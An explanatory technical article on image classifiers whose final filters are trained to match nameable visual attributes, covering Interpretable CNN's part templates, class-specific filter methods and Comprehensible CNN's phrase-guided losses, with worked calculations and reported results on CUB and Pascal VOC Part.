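# Image classifiers whose final filters correspond to nameable visual attributes

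## Filters, attributes and class scores

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed set of classes, such as one of 200 bird species. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples, and the millions of numbers they compute between picture and answer have no obvious meaning to a person. Since about 2018, several research groups have designed classifiers whose last steps people can read. In these designs, each pattern detector near the end of the network should respond to one visual attribute. An attribute is a property that people can see and name and that several classes may share, such as a striped coat, an orange beak or a red leg. The classifier then scores each class by summing over the attributes present in the picture.

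### From pixels to a class score

The designs start from a convolutional network. The network receives a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A filter is a small grid of learned weights, often three positions by three. The network lays the filter over one spot of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds up the products and usually sets a negative result to zero. It repeats this calculation across the whole image. The results form a new grid, called the feature map, in which high values mark where the filter's pattern occurs.

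Each layer holds many filters and produces one map per filter. The next layer's filters slide over the whole stack of maps, so they can combine patterns found by earlier filters. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced such connections in the network InceptionV1 and found dog-head detectors that combine eyes, snout, fur and tongue. The maps also shrink from layer to layer. AlexNet, the 2012 network behind much of the early evidence, takes an image of 227 by 227 pixels and produces 96 maps of 55 by 55 positions in its first convolutional layer and 256 maps of 13 by 13 in its fifth. ResNet-50, a later and deeper network, ends with 2,048 maps of 7 by 7. The stack of convolutional layers is called the backbone. Researchers usually start with a backbone already trained to classify ImageNet, whose standard version has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

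Each position in a late feature map depends on a region of the image called its receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim's *receptive field*, a software library that computes these regions, lists a width of 483 pixels for ResNet-50. The usual input is only 224 pixels wide, so each of the 49 positions in a final map can in principle react to every pixel. In practice, Luo, Li and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that a pixel's influence falls off from the centre like a bell curve, and that the pixels with real effect cover only a fraction of the theoretical region. Still, any patch of the image identified as the part a filter responded to is an approximation.

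Pooling then reduces each map to a single number. Average pooling takes the mean over all positions, and max pooling takes the largest value. The choice matters for small attributes. Suppose an orange beak produces a response of 0.98 at one of the 49 positions and zero elsewhere. Max pooling gives 0.98, while average pooling gives 0.02, because the mean also depends on how much of the picture the attribute fills.

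After pooling, the image has become a list of numbers, one per filter. If each filter stands for an attribute, this list is the attribute layer, and the number p_d is the response of attribute d. A linear layer turns the list into class scores. For every pair of attribute d and class k it holds a class weight w_dk, and the score of class k is

s_k = Σ_d p_d · w_dk

Many networks also add a constant for each class. Each product p_d · w_dk is the contribution of attribute d to class k. Take two attributes, "striped coat" and "hooves", two classes, zebra and tiger, and a photograph with a response of 0.9 for the coat and 0.8 for the hooves:

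| Attribute | Response | Weight for zebra | Contribution to zebra | Weight for tiger | Contribution to tiger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped coat | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Hooves | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Class score | | | 3.0 | | 1.8 |

Zebra scores 1.2 higher than tiger. As the table shows, the stripes contribute equally to both classes, so the whole difference comes from the hooves. The softmax, a standard last step, converts the scores into probabilities of about 77% for zebra and 23% for tiger.

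Ordinary training also allows negative weights. If the tiger's weight for hooves were −1.0, the tiger's score would drop to 1.0, and part of the explanation would be that the animal is not a tiger because it has hooves. Some designs prevent this with a non-negative layer, in which class weights are zero or positive, so a present attribute never lowers a score. People tend to find such explanations easier to follow. However, with this restriction, zebra and tiger would tie at 1.8 if tall grass hid the hooves, and the network would need another attribute that only one of them has, such as an orange coat.

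A classifier of this kind is called intrinsically interpretable because its own computation is meant to serve as its explanation. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (Barbiero, 2026) places several families of networks in this category, including prototype networks, which compare an image with learned examples, and concept bottlenecks, which pass every decision through a layer of human concepts. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a finished model, such as Grad-CAM, which colours the image regions that mattered for a class. The table above needs no such method because the contributions add up to the score. However, this explanation is exact only from the attribute layer onward. How the backbone arrived at 0.8 for hooves remains as obscure as in any other network, and the label "hooves" is correct only if the filter really responds to hooves.

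### CUB, the usual test

Checking a label like "hooves" requires photographs annotated with their attributes. Most experiments in this field use CUB, which Wah, Branson and colleagues described in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (2011). They collected its 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species from Flickr and had crowd workers filter them. TensorFlow's library, which distributes the data, lists 5,994 training images, or about 30 per species, and 5,794 test images.

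CUB is attractive because its labels are detailed. Five workers per image marked the positions of 15 body parts, and the dataset records the median of their clicks. Workers also answered 28 questions about each bird, such as the colour of its belly, with 15 colours to choose from. The answers amount to 312 yes-or-no attributes, most of which describe the colour, pattern or shape of one part. Bird species suit the purpose because they share the same parts and often differ in only a few visible details. They are also hard to tell apart, and the best baseline that Wah and colleagues reported for whole, uncropped images was 10.3% correct.

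Wah and colleagues caution that the attribute labels in CUB, which come from crowd workers, contain more error and personal judgement than the species labels. Caltech, which hosts the data, warns that some CUB photographs also appear in ImageNet, so a backbone pretrained on ImageNet may already have seen some of the test photographs, which could inflate its accuracy.

### What ordinary networks learn about attributes

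ResNet-50 ends with pooling and a linear layer, so the formula for s_k describes it exactly. Its filters might correspond to attributes without any special design, and some early findings supported this.

In 2014, Ozeki and Okatani's *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks in Terms of Category-level Attributes* examined an AlexNet-type network trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes without any attribute labels. They showed it photographs of 50 kinds of animal for which people had listed 85 attributes. For each attribute, they found which of the 4,096 units in a late layer best separated animals with the attribute from those without it. They measured separation by the overlap between the two distributions of responses, from 0 (perfect separation) to 1 (none). The best unit for "stripes" had an overlap of 0.363, and the images that activated it most showed zebras, raccoons, tigers and skunks.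 These animals share few visible features besides stripes, so the unit probably detects stripes themselves. Visual attributes were generally separated better than non-visual ones such as "smart" (0.752) and "smelly" (0.756).

A unit could score well on an attribute without detecting the attribute itself. The best unit for "hands" separated the images better than the stripe unit did, with an overlap of 0.286, but it appeared to detect primates, the only animals in the set with that label. The best unit for "plankton" had an overlap of 0.145, probably because blue water in an image indicates an animal that eats plankton. The stripe unit is in a fully connected layer, where each unit draws on the whole image, so it is not a filter and has no feature map to show where the stripes are.

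In *On the Relationship between Visual Attributes and Convolutional Networks* (2015), Escorcia, Niebles and Ghanem examined how many units are needed to represent an attribute. They took 9,600 ImageNet photographs with labels for 25 attributes, recorded all of AlexNet's roughly 660,000 activations for each photograph, and fitted a linear predictor for each attribute under a constraint that forces most weights to zero. They called the units that kept a nonzero weight attribute-centric nodes. About 1.2% of the network was enough to reproduce the labels almost perfectly. The network also relies on these nodes to classify images. Switching off the nodes for all 25 attributes reduced ImageNet accuracy more than switching off the same number of random nodes in the same layers, in some settings by more than 20%. Removing the nodes for "black", "brown" and "furry" reduced accuracy most for classes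 such as the indri (a lemur) and the Chesapeake Bay retriever, and did not reduce it for bathtubs.

So a network trained only on object classes learns attributes and uses them. But 1.2% of 660,000 nodes is nearly 8,000. That figure somewhat overstates how widely the attributes are spread, because Escorcia and colleagues counted every position of a feature map as a separate node, and each filter in AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 169 positions. Even so, the network did not come close to having one filter per attribute, and attributes that often occur together, such as "furry" and "brown", shared nodes.

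In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) used images labelled with 1,197 concepts, from colours to whole scenes, to compare the best single filter for each concept with a weighted combination of all filters in the layer. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the combination did at least as well for 88.1% of concepts at detecting whether the concept was present, and for 75.7% at outlining it. Some advantage is expected, because a combination has more freedom than a single filter. But for most kinds of concept, accuracy at detecting presence kept rising until the combination included about 50 of the layer's 256 filters. A single filter could also respond to several related concepts, as one did to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows.

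Polysemantic filters respond to several unrelated things, so they correspond to no single attribute. Olah and colleagues give a well-known example from InceptionV1, a unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether some subtle likeness connects the three, they generated images that excite the unit, and found eyes, whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts side by side. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, report a filter in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 that matters for both "digital clock" and "cauliflower". They compared the activity in the previous layer that excites the filter for each class, since similar patterns would suggest that it might be detecting something clocks and cauliflowers share. The similarity was only 0.47 on a scale where 1 means identical, below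 the cut-off of 0.5 that they had picked by hand. The experiments in *PURE* (2024) show that filters within ResNet-50 range from those that encode one feature or a few similar ones to those that respond to clearly separate groups of images.

The usual explanation is that a network has more things to detect than it has filters, and two patterns that rarely occur in the same picture can share a filter with little risk of confusion. Olah and colleagues call this superposition. In InceptionV1 they found a clean car detector in one layer and saw that the next layer spread its signal over several units that mostly detect dogs.

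Filters can mix attributes even without a shortage, because ordinary training adjusts the weights only to reduce errors in the class scores, and very different filters can yield the same scores. In the zebra example, suppose a mixed filter that responds to stripes and hooves together replaces the hooves filter, so that the responses are 0.9 for stripes and 1.7 for the mixture. If the weights are 0.5 and 1.5 for zebra, and 2.0 and 0 for tiger, the scores are again 3.0 and 1.8, and they match the original scores for every other image as well. A training signal that depends only on the scores therefore cannot favour the version a person would find readable.

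The problem persists in current networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes single neurons as often responding strongly to concepts that seem to people to be unrelated. Methods for repairing such neurons after training have improved. Hesse and colleagues split the clock-and-cauliflower filter into two by dividing its incoming connections, without changing the network's output, but their method needs class labels. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) needs no labels. It collects the image regions that excite a unit most, groups them by the earlier units responsible, and builds one sub-unit per group, so that the sub-units always add up to the original response. The method also works on DINOv2, a large vision transformer rather than a convolutional network. But because the sub-units are added together again before the next layer, each class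 still has a single weight for clock and cauliflower together.

The classifiers in the following sections are instead meant to learn this separation during training, and they have to meet three requirements. Each filter should respond to one attribute, which requires something in training beyond the class label. Each filter also needs a name, or at least a set of pictures that shows a person what it detects. Finally, the calculation of a class score from the attributes has to be short enough for a person to read. ResNet-50 would fail this third requirement even if each of its filters responded to only one attribute, because each class score is a sum of 2,048 contributions, some positive and some negative.

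## Interpretable CNN: a loss that ties each filter to one object part

The class label of a training photograph identifies the animal but doesn't specify what any single filter should detect. Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, added a loss that pushes each filter in the last convolutional layers towards one part of one kind of animal, such as the head of a cat. The method, Interpretable CNN (short for convolutional neural network), needs no labels for parts and relies instead on where a filter responds. A head appears once in a picture of a cat, so a head filter should produce a single compact peak in its feature map. A filter that responds all over the animal more likely detects a texture. Zhang and colleagues also assume that different animals do not share parts, so a filter for cat heads should not respond to dogs. Even the left and right eyes of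 one animal may get separate filters, because their surroundings differ.

### Templates and masks

Interpretable CNN expresses these assumptions as a set of ideal feature maps, called templates. A feature map has n by n positions, and the part may appear at any of them, so each filter has n² positive templates, one per position. The template for position μ is itself an n by n grid, with the value

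t_ij = τ · max(1 − β · d/n, −1)

at position (i, j). Here d is the number of horizontal and vertical steps from (i, j) to μ, and τ and β are positive constants. The value is highest at μ and falls with distance until it reaches −τ. One more template, the negative template, holds −τ everywhere and stands for images without the part.

Take a map of 3 by 3 positions and β = 4, the value that Zhang and colleagues used. At distance 0 the template value is τ. At distance 1 it is τ · (1 − 4/3), or −τ/3. At distance 2 the formula would give −5τ/3, but the lower limit holds it at −τ, and the same goes for longer distances. The template for the top-left position is therefore:

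| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | τ | −τ/3 | −τ |
| Middle | −τ/3 | −τ | −τ |
| Bottom | −τ | −τ | −τ |

A map's fit to a template is the sum of its responses, each multiplied by the template value at the same position. For example, two maps could have the same total activity, one with a single response of 36 in the top-left corner and the other with 18 there and 18 in the bottom-right. Zhang and colleagues set τ to 0.5/n², which is 1/18 here. The first map's fit is 36τ = 2. The second map's fit is 18τ − 18τ = 0, because the second peak cancels the first, and no other positive template gives a higher fit. Raising both peaks to 36 would still give 0. Two responses of 18 side by side would give 18τ − 6τ, or about 0.67, so a part slightly wider than one position still gets a positive fit.

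The fit determines how probable a map is under a template:

p(x|T) = exp(fit) / Z_T

Z_T is the sum of exp(fit) over the filter's maps for all training images, so the probabilities add up to 1. Under the top-left template, the map with one peak is about 7.4 (e²) times as probable as the map with two.

The templates also serve as masks. For every image, the network finds the strongest position in each feature map, multiplies the map by the template for that position and sets negative results to zero. In the 3 by 3 example, only the peak stays above zero. VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, ends with maps of 14 by 14 positions, where the template is positive up to three steps from the peak. The mask therefore keeps at most 25 of the 196 positions. The network never uses the negative template as a mask, because whether the part should be there depends on the image's class, which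 is unknown for a new image.

### The loss

A mask hides stray responses from the next layer, but the filter can still produce them. To discourage them at the source, Zhang and colleagues add a loss for each filter f:

Loss_f = −MI(X; T) = −Σ_T p(T) Σ_x p(x|T) log [p(x|T) / p(x)]

X is the set of maps that the filter produces over the training images, and T is the set of n² + 1 templates. The prior p(T) is how often each template should apply. The paper's settings make it equal for all templates, or 1/10 each in the 3 by 3 case. The term p(x) is the prior-weighted average of p(x|T) over the templates. MI stands for mutual information, which measures how much one can learn from a map about which template applies. It is high when each map clearly fits only one template, and training raises it by lowering the loss.

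Zhang and colleagues prove that the loss splits into three terms:

Loss_f = −H(T) + H({T⁻, T⁺} | X) + Σ_x p(T⁺, x) · H(T⁺ | X = x)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. T⁻ is the negative template, and T⁺ is the set of positive templates. The first term is a constant. The second term, the inter-category entropy, is the uncertainty about whether a map shows the part. Since the negative template stands for all other classes, lowering this term pushes the filter to respond to only one class. The third term, the spatial entropy, is the uncertainty about where the part is, given that it is present.

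If Z_T is equal for all templates, the example map with one peak has 80% of the probability on the top-left position and a spatial entropy of 1.3 bits. The map with two peaks has 29% on each of the two corners, with the rest spread out, and an entropy of 2.7 bits. Nine equally likely positions would give 3.2 bits.

Training assigns each filter to the class whose images activate it most. For an image of that class, the loss compares the filter's map with the template centered on the map's peak. This roughly means strengthening responses near the peak and weakening distant ones. For any other image, the loss uses the negative template and weakens all responses. The total training loss is the usual classification loss plus this loss with a small weight.

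### Do the filters settle on parts?

Zhang and colleagues modified four networks: AlexNet, VGG-16 and two smaller relatives of VGG-16 called VGG-M and VGG-S. In each, they converted the last convolutional layer into an interpretable layer and added a second one on top. In most experiments, they trained a network to distinguish images of one kind of animal from other images.

Their first measure, part interpretability, adapts Network Dissection, a method that matches filters to labelled concepts. For each filter, they kept the strongest 0.5% of responses, enlarged those regions to the size of the image and compared them with hand-drawn outlines of the animal's parts. Overlap is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. A filter matches a part in an image if the overlap exceeds 0.2. For each part, they calculated the share of images containing that part in which the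 filter matched it, and the filter's score is the highest of these shares.

The second measure, location instability, uses only the position of the peak. If a filter detects shoulders, the distance from its peak to the animal's head should change little between images. Zhang and colleagues divided this distance by the image diagonal, computed its standard deviation over the 100 images with the strongest responses, and averaged over landmarks and filters. Lower is better. On Pascal VOC Part, a dataset with part outlines for six kinds of animal, the averages for single-category networks were:

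| Network | Part interpretability, ordinary → interpretable | Location instability, ordinary → interpretable | Accuracy, ordinary → interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.348 → 0.654 | 0.140 → 0.088 | 95.40% → 93.93% |
| VGG-M | 0.357 → 0.708 | 0.141 → 0.088 | 96.82% → 94.17% |
| VGG-S | 0.257 → 0.390 | 0.139 → 0.089 | 97.74% → 95.47% |
| VGG-16 | 0.495 → 0.770 | 0.139 → 0.096 | 98.66% → 95.39% |

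On average, a filter in the modified VGG-16 matches its best part in 77% of the images that show that part. But the parts are broad. Birds are divided into only four, and "head" includes the beak and eyes. The overlap threshold is also fairly loose, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*, an extended account of the method. They add that a filter may come to detect a region without a name, such as the join between torso and tail, and call the choice of measure an open problem.

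The extended account also reports results that separate the effects of the extra layer, the mask and the loss. On CUB, the full method reduced location instability for VGG-16 from 0.137 to 0.076, or from about 43 to 24 pixels in an image 224 pixels square. An ordinary extra layer alone reduced it to 0.097, about two thirds of that improvement. On Pascal VOC Part, the extra layer accounts for about a third of the improvement and the mask for most of the rest. With the mask but without the loss, VGG-16 reached 0.094, slightly better than the full method's 0.096.

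The loss had a larger effect on stray responses. With the loss, 57% of the activity in VGG-16's interpretable filters, measured before masking, fell within the area that the mask keeps, compared with 37% when the network trained with the mask alone. The loss also tied filters more closely to their classes. In a VGG-16 trained on several animals, a filter's average peak response was about 12 times as high for its own class as for others, compared with about 3 times without the loss. So the extra layer and the mask account for much of the stability in a filter's peak position, while the loss mainly reduces activity elsewhere in the image and on other animals.

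The effect on accuracy depends on the task. For single animals, VGG-16's error rate on Pascal VOC Part rose from 1.3% to 4.6%. But when one network had to tell all six animals apart, accuracy rose from 89.71% to 91.60% for VGG-16 and from 78.15% to 86.13% for VGG-S. Zhang and colleagues suggest that filters with clear meanings early in training make later learning easier. The extra layer could also have helped, since the ordinary networks in this comparison did not have it. The CUB experiments do not settle the matter, because the networks only had to separate birds from random images, not tell the 200 species apart.

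### Parts without names or colours

Interpretable CNN's filters detect object parts, which fall short of attributes such as "red leg" or "striped coat", partly because the filters have no names. Zhang and colleagues inspected them and assigned part names by hand. Of the filters they labelled, 75% in the horse network detected the torso and 56% in the cat network detected eyes. Comprehensible CNN, a later design, avoids manual naming by training filters to match word phrases.

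Each filter is also tied to a single class, so zebras and tigers could not share a filter for stripes, although shared attributes let people compare classes. The restriction becomes a bigger problem as the number of classes grows. VGG-16 has 512 filters in its last layer, so 200 bird species would get two or three each. The extended account lists this as a drawback, along with the assumption that every image contains a single object.

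The templates exclude textures by design, because a striped coat covers much of the animal and produces no single peak. A filter for orange beaks would peak at the same place as a filter for beaks of any colour, so neither measure could distinguish them, although the attributes in CUB do. A model can also locate a part correctly and still get its colour wrong. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (2026) describes a newer model that locates 12 named bird parts and predicts the colour of each. For one Tennessee warbler, it located the back, nape and beak correctly but predicted the wrong colour for each with at least 97% confidence.

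Interpretable CNN follows its interpretable layers with fully connected layers, which mix the outputs of all filters before any class gets a score. The class score therefore can't be read as a simple sum over filters either. Zhang and colleagues had to apply a separate explanation method to the trained network to show how much each part contributed to a prediction.

Zhang and colleagues did not test the method on residual networks such as ResNet-50, in which skip connections add a layer's input to its output, so one feature map can carry the patterns of several filters. Shen, Wei and colleagues, including Zhang, later did so in *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021). On single animals from Pascal VOC Part, the method lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18, a smaller residual network, from 97.77% to 93.30%.

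Shen and colleagues also objected that the templates confine filters to "ball-like areas". Their own method uses no templates and instead sorts a layer's filters into groups, which it updates during training. Its loss rewards high correlation between feature maps within a group and low correlation between groups, so that filters respond at the same places across images as others in their group, and at different places from filters in other groups. A group can then cover a bird's head in its actual shape, or a region without a fixed shape, such as the sky. ResNet-18 kept 96.90% accuracy with this method, and VGG-16 kept 97.12%, against 95.39% with Interpretable CNN. However, the method assigns meaning to groups rather than individual filters, and the groups still have no names.

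Related models that discover parts from class labels kept the preference for compact parts for several years. According to *PDiscoFormer* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2024), such models need a strong rule about shape when they start from a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. The compactness rule suits birds, whose parts are compact and usually appear once, but not plants, which have many leaves and long stems. Aniraj and colleagues started from the vision transformer DINOv2 and required only that parts form connected patches of any size or number, with some supporting changes to the training. In flower photographs, the regions their method found overlapped the flower by about 70% or more. Regions from an earlier method with the compactness rule overlapped it by 19% to 49% with a convolutional network, depending on the number of parts, and by at most 13% with a vision transformer.

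A peak or patch on the right object part does not prove that the model used only the pixels beneath it, because each position in a late layer depends on a large area of the image. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (2026) addresses this leakage with a two-stage model. The first stage finds the parts, and the second processes each part separately, starting from the input, so that information cannot pass between them.

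### Filters for whole classes

A second line of work ties filters to classes instead of object parts. Filters that respond to more than one class cause problems here too. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a filter that responds strongly to dogs (0.92) and weakly to cats (0.31). Amplifying filters associated with cats, including ones like this, sometimes raised the network's confidence that the image showed a dog.

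Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, separated the classes with gates, which are learned numbers between 0 and 1, one for each pair of filter and class. Training alternates between an ordinary mode, in which the network classifies an image with all its filters, and a gated mode, in which it first multiplies each feature map by that filter's gate for the image's true class. In the gated mode, the network recognises a plane using only the filters whose gates are open for planes. A penalty applies when the gates add up to more than a set limit, which keeps most of them closed. Every filter still has at least one gate fully open, and similar classes can share a filter. At test time the true class is unknown, so the network runs without gates.

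Liang and colleagues confirmed the separation by removing filters from a small residual network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes. After they removed the filters whose gates for "plane" exceeded 0.5, the network could no longer recognise planes. An ordinary network still could after losing the 10% of its filters that responded most to planes. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about the same with gates (91.9%) as without (91.7%), but on ImageNet the gates lowered it from 69.8% to 67.8%.

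In *PICNN*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2024) replaced the gates with random draws. Their network learns a probability for each pair of filter and class. For every training image, it draws a cluster of filters according to these probabilities, and the classifier is trained to classify the image correctly both with all filters and with the cluster alone. Using the true class to choose the cluster would leak the answer, because the classifier could infer the class from the set of active filters. When Guo and colleagues tried this, the loss for the cluster quickly fell to zero. PICNN therefore draws the class from the network's current prediction.

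With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, PICNN classified 95.1% of test images correctly with all filters, 94.8% with only the cluster for the class and 33.3% with only the remaining filters. When Guo and colleagues retrained the same network with gates, the three figures were 83.0%, 50.5% and 65.9%. These results are much worse than those Liang and colleagues reported for their own network, though differences in architecture and training may explain part of the gap. Guo and colleagues also describe Interpretable CNN's filters as not class-specific, which seems to conflict with its negative template and the responses that Zhang and colleagues measured.

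Class-specific filters are only partly interpretable. A cluster for "plane" identifies the evidence for planes but not whether that evidence is a wing, a tail or the blue sky behind them, so an explanation built from such filters adds little to the class name.

Class-specific filters also seem to reduce accuracy more as the number of classes grows. PICNN lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 75.5% to 72.4% on a dataset with 100 classes, and from 61.9% to 55.5% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, added a term to the loss that raised or lowered the class selectivity of all filters, meaning the gap between a filter's average response to the class that activates it most and its average response to the others. Raising selectivity reduced accuracy in every network they tried. Lowering it improved ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet by more than 2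 percentage points, and a smaller network on CIFAR-10 lost no accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5. These results count against filters reserved for one class, but not against filters for attributes, because a filter for red legs should respond to every species that has them, which class-specific training discourages.

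## Comprehensible CNN: filters trained to match word phrases

To learn a filter that detects red legs across species, a network needs some indication of which training photographs show them. *Comprehensible Convolutional Neural Networks via Guided Concept Learning* (Wickramanayake, Hsu and Lee, 2021) takes this information from written descriptions of the photographs. Its model, Comprehensible CNN, assigns one filter to each of several hundred phrases, such as "red leg" and "orange beak". Every filter therefore has a name before training begins, unlike the filters of Interpretable CNN.

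### From sentences to filters

Reed, Akata and colleagues collected the descriptions for *Learning Deep Representations of Fine-Grained Visual Descriptions* (2016). They gathered ten sentences for every photograph in CUB and in Flowers, a dataset of 8,189 photographs of 102 kinds of flower. They asked crowd workers to describe the visible appearance of the bird or flower in at least ten words, without mentioning the species name, the background or any action. The workers also saw a diagram naming the parts. This produced nearly 118,000 sentences for CUB alone.

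A program tags the nouns and adjectives in each sentence and joins each noun to its adjectives. For example, a sentence about a white bird with a black head yields "white bird" and "black head". Many such phrases do little to tell species apart, so Wickramanayake and colleagues rank them by tf-idf, a score from document search. They treat all the phrases written about one species as a single document. In the usual version, the score of a phrase for a species is

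tf · log(N / n)

where tf is how often the phrase occurs in that species' document, N is the number of species and n is the number of species whose documents contain the phrase. A phrase that occurs in all 200 documents scores zero, because log 1 = 0, however often the workers wrote it.

Wickramanayake and colleagues keep the 20 highest-scoring phrases for each species. CUB's 200 species would give 4,000 phrases if none were shared, but the merged list has only 398. Each phrase is therefore on the lists of about ten species on average, so most filters can be used for several classes. The list for Flowers has 296 phrases. The list for Pascal VOC Part, which covers six kinds of animal, has 52 phrases, taken from Wikipedia's descriptions of the animals rather than descriptions of single photographs.

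The network starts with an ordinary backbone, VGG-16 in most experiments. A new concept layer follows the backbone's last convolutional layer and has one 1 × 1 filter per phrase. Each filter computes a weighted sum of all the backbone's responses at a single position, so it can combine several mixed backbone filters into a detector for "red leg". This is consistent with Fong and Vedaldi's findings about combinations of filters. Average pooling and a linear layer then produce the class scores.

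### The losses

The total loss is

L = L_A + λ (L_u + L_s + L_c)

L_A is the usual classification loss, and λ is 0.4. The other three terms tie the filters to their phrases.

The uniqueness loss, L_u, treats each filter as a yes-or-no detector for its phrase:

L_u = −Σ_k [z_k log y_k + (1 − z_k) log(1 − y_k)], with y_k = 1 / (1 + e^(−v_k))

Here v_k is the pooled response of filter k minus the average pooled response, and y_k is v_k mapped to the range from 0 to 1. The label z_k is 1 if the photograph's description contains phrase k and 0 otherwise. When v_k = 2, y_k is 0.88, and the loss is 0.13 if the description contains the phrase and 2.13 if it does not. This loss discourages a filter from responding to several attributes. In a network trained without it, filter 217, the one for "red leg", responded to red legs, white patches and black beaks.

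The labels can be wrong because z_k is also 0 when the attribute is visible but no worker mentioned it. For example, a photograph that clearly shows red legs can be labeled as not showing them.

The uniqueness loss alone cannot separate attributes that usually occur together. Most of the CUB training photographs with a red leg also have a white patch, so a filter that detects white patches gives the right answer for "red leg" on most of them. Without the two remaining losses, the filter for "red leg" (filter 217) learned to detect white patches, and the filter for "green head" learned to detect yellow beaks.

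The semantic loss, L_s, addresses this by placing feature maps and phrases in a common space, which has 24 dimensions for CUB. One learned layer converts the feature map of filter k into a point f_k. Another converts phrase k, represented by the sum of its word vectors, into a point u_k. The loss compares them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle:

L_s = Σ_k z_k Σ_k′≠k max(0, cos(f_k, u_k′) − cos(f_k, u_k) + α)

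The feature map for "red leg" should be closer to the phrase "red leg" than to any other phrase, by a margin α. Wickramanayake and colleagues set α to 1, which is so strict that similarities of 0.9 for "red leg" and 0.7 for "white patch" still give a loss of 0.8. If the filters for both phrases respond to the white patch in the same way, their identical feature maps become the same point, which cannot be closest to both phrases. The two filters have to respond differently to lower the loss.

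The counter-image loss, L_c, compares the photograph with another one whose description lacks the phrase:

L_c = Σ_k max(0, cos(f′_k, u_k) − cos(f_k, u_k) + β)

The sum covers the phrases that fit the first photograph but not the second, f′_k is the point for the second photograph, and β is 0.5. This loss penalises a filter whose map matches its phrase about as well when the attribute is missing as when it is present. If the similarity to "red leg" is 0.9 for a photograph with red legs and 0.8 for one without, the loss is 0.4. If the second value falls to 0.2, the loss is zero. The most useful counter-image for "red leg" is a bird with a white patch and legs of another colour. Training pairs each batch of photographs with a shuffled copy of itself instead of searching for such counter-images. If two attributes always occurred together, no counter-image could separate them.

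### What the losses achieved

Wickramanayake and colleagues trained the network five times with each combination of losses. They measured classification accuracy and what they call association accuracy, which measures how well the filters match their names. For each filter, they took the ten photographs with the highest responses and located the region of strongest response in each. An association counts as correct if the region overlaps the right body part and its appearance fits the phrase, so a black beak is an error for "red beak". CUB-Families contains the same photographs as CUB, sorted into 37 families instead of 200 species.

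| Losses | CUB, classification | CUB, association | CUB-Families, classification | CUB-Families, association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 73.3% | – | 88.2% | – |
| With uniqueness | 77.2% | 78.8% | 89.2% | 78.6% |
| With semantic and counter-image | 74.9% | 61.9% | 88.6% | 72.6% |
| All | 80.1% | 84.1% | 90.6% | 81.7% |

The uniqueness loss contributes most to association accuracy on CUB, and the other two losses add about 5 percentage points. An association accuracy of 84.1% is good evidence that most filters detect what their names describe when they respond most strongly. It is less informative about weaker responses, which also contribute to the class scores. For example, a filter could respond to red legs in the ten photographs that activate it most, and respond moderately to white patches in hundreds of others.

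Classification accuracy rose from 73.3% to 80.1%, probably because the descriptions contain information about the birds that the species labels lack, and tf-idf favours the phrases that distinguish species. Comprehensible CNN also has this advantage over the other interpretable models in the comparison, which learned from class labels alone. Class activation mapping (CAM) uses average pooling and a linear layer, as Comprehensible CNN does, but no phrases. CI-GC trains a network to give consistent Grad-CAM explanations, and ProtoPNet compares parts of an image with learned prototypes.

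| Model | CUB, VGG-16 | CUB, ResNet-101 | Pascal VOC Part, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 70.3% | 85.7% | 89.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 69.8% | 72.6% | 84.3% |
| CI-GC | 75.3% | 77.6% | 90.0% |
| Interpretable CNN | did not converge | – | 72.4% |
| Comprehensible CNN | 80.1% | 86.8% | 90.9% |

With VGG-16, Comprehensible CNN is almost 10 points more accurate than CAM on CUB. With ResNet-101, a stronger backbone, the difference is only 1.1 points. So by 2021 the phrases hardly improved the accuracy of a good network, but they did give its filters names. Black-box models designed to tell similar species apart scored between 87.3% and 89.4% at the time.

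The figure for Interpretable CNN on Pascal VOC Part may be too low. Zhang and colleagues reported 91.60% for the same backbone on the six animals in that dataset, although the set-ups may differ. Interpretable CNN's failure to converge on CUB is less surprising, given how many classes that dataset has.

### Homogeneity and singleness

Wickramanayake and colleagues also measured how consistent the filters are, using two scores that do not depend on the phrases. They divided the bird into head, torso, legs and tail. A filter counts as active for a region if the area of its strongest response covers at least one marked point in that region.

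Homogeneity measures whether a filter responds to the same region in different photographs:

H(k) = max_a |I_k^a| / |D|

D is the set of photographs that activate filter k, and I_k^a is the subset in which it is active for region a. Singleness measures whether the filter keeps to one thing within a photograph:

S(k) = (1/|D|) Σ_i 1 / overlap(k, A_i)

The overlap is the number of annotations in photograph i that the filter's area covers. For example, a filter that is active in ten photographs might cover the head in all of them and also the torso in four. Its homogeneity is 1. If each region counts as one annotation, its singleness is (6 · 1 + 4 · 0.5) / 10 = 0.8.

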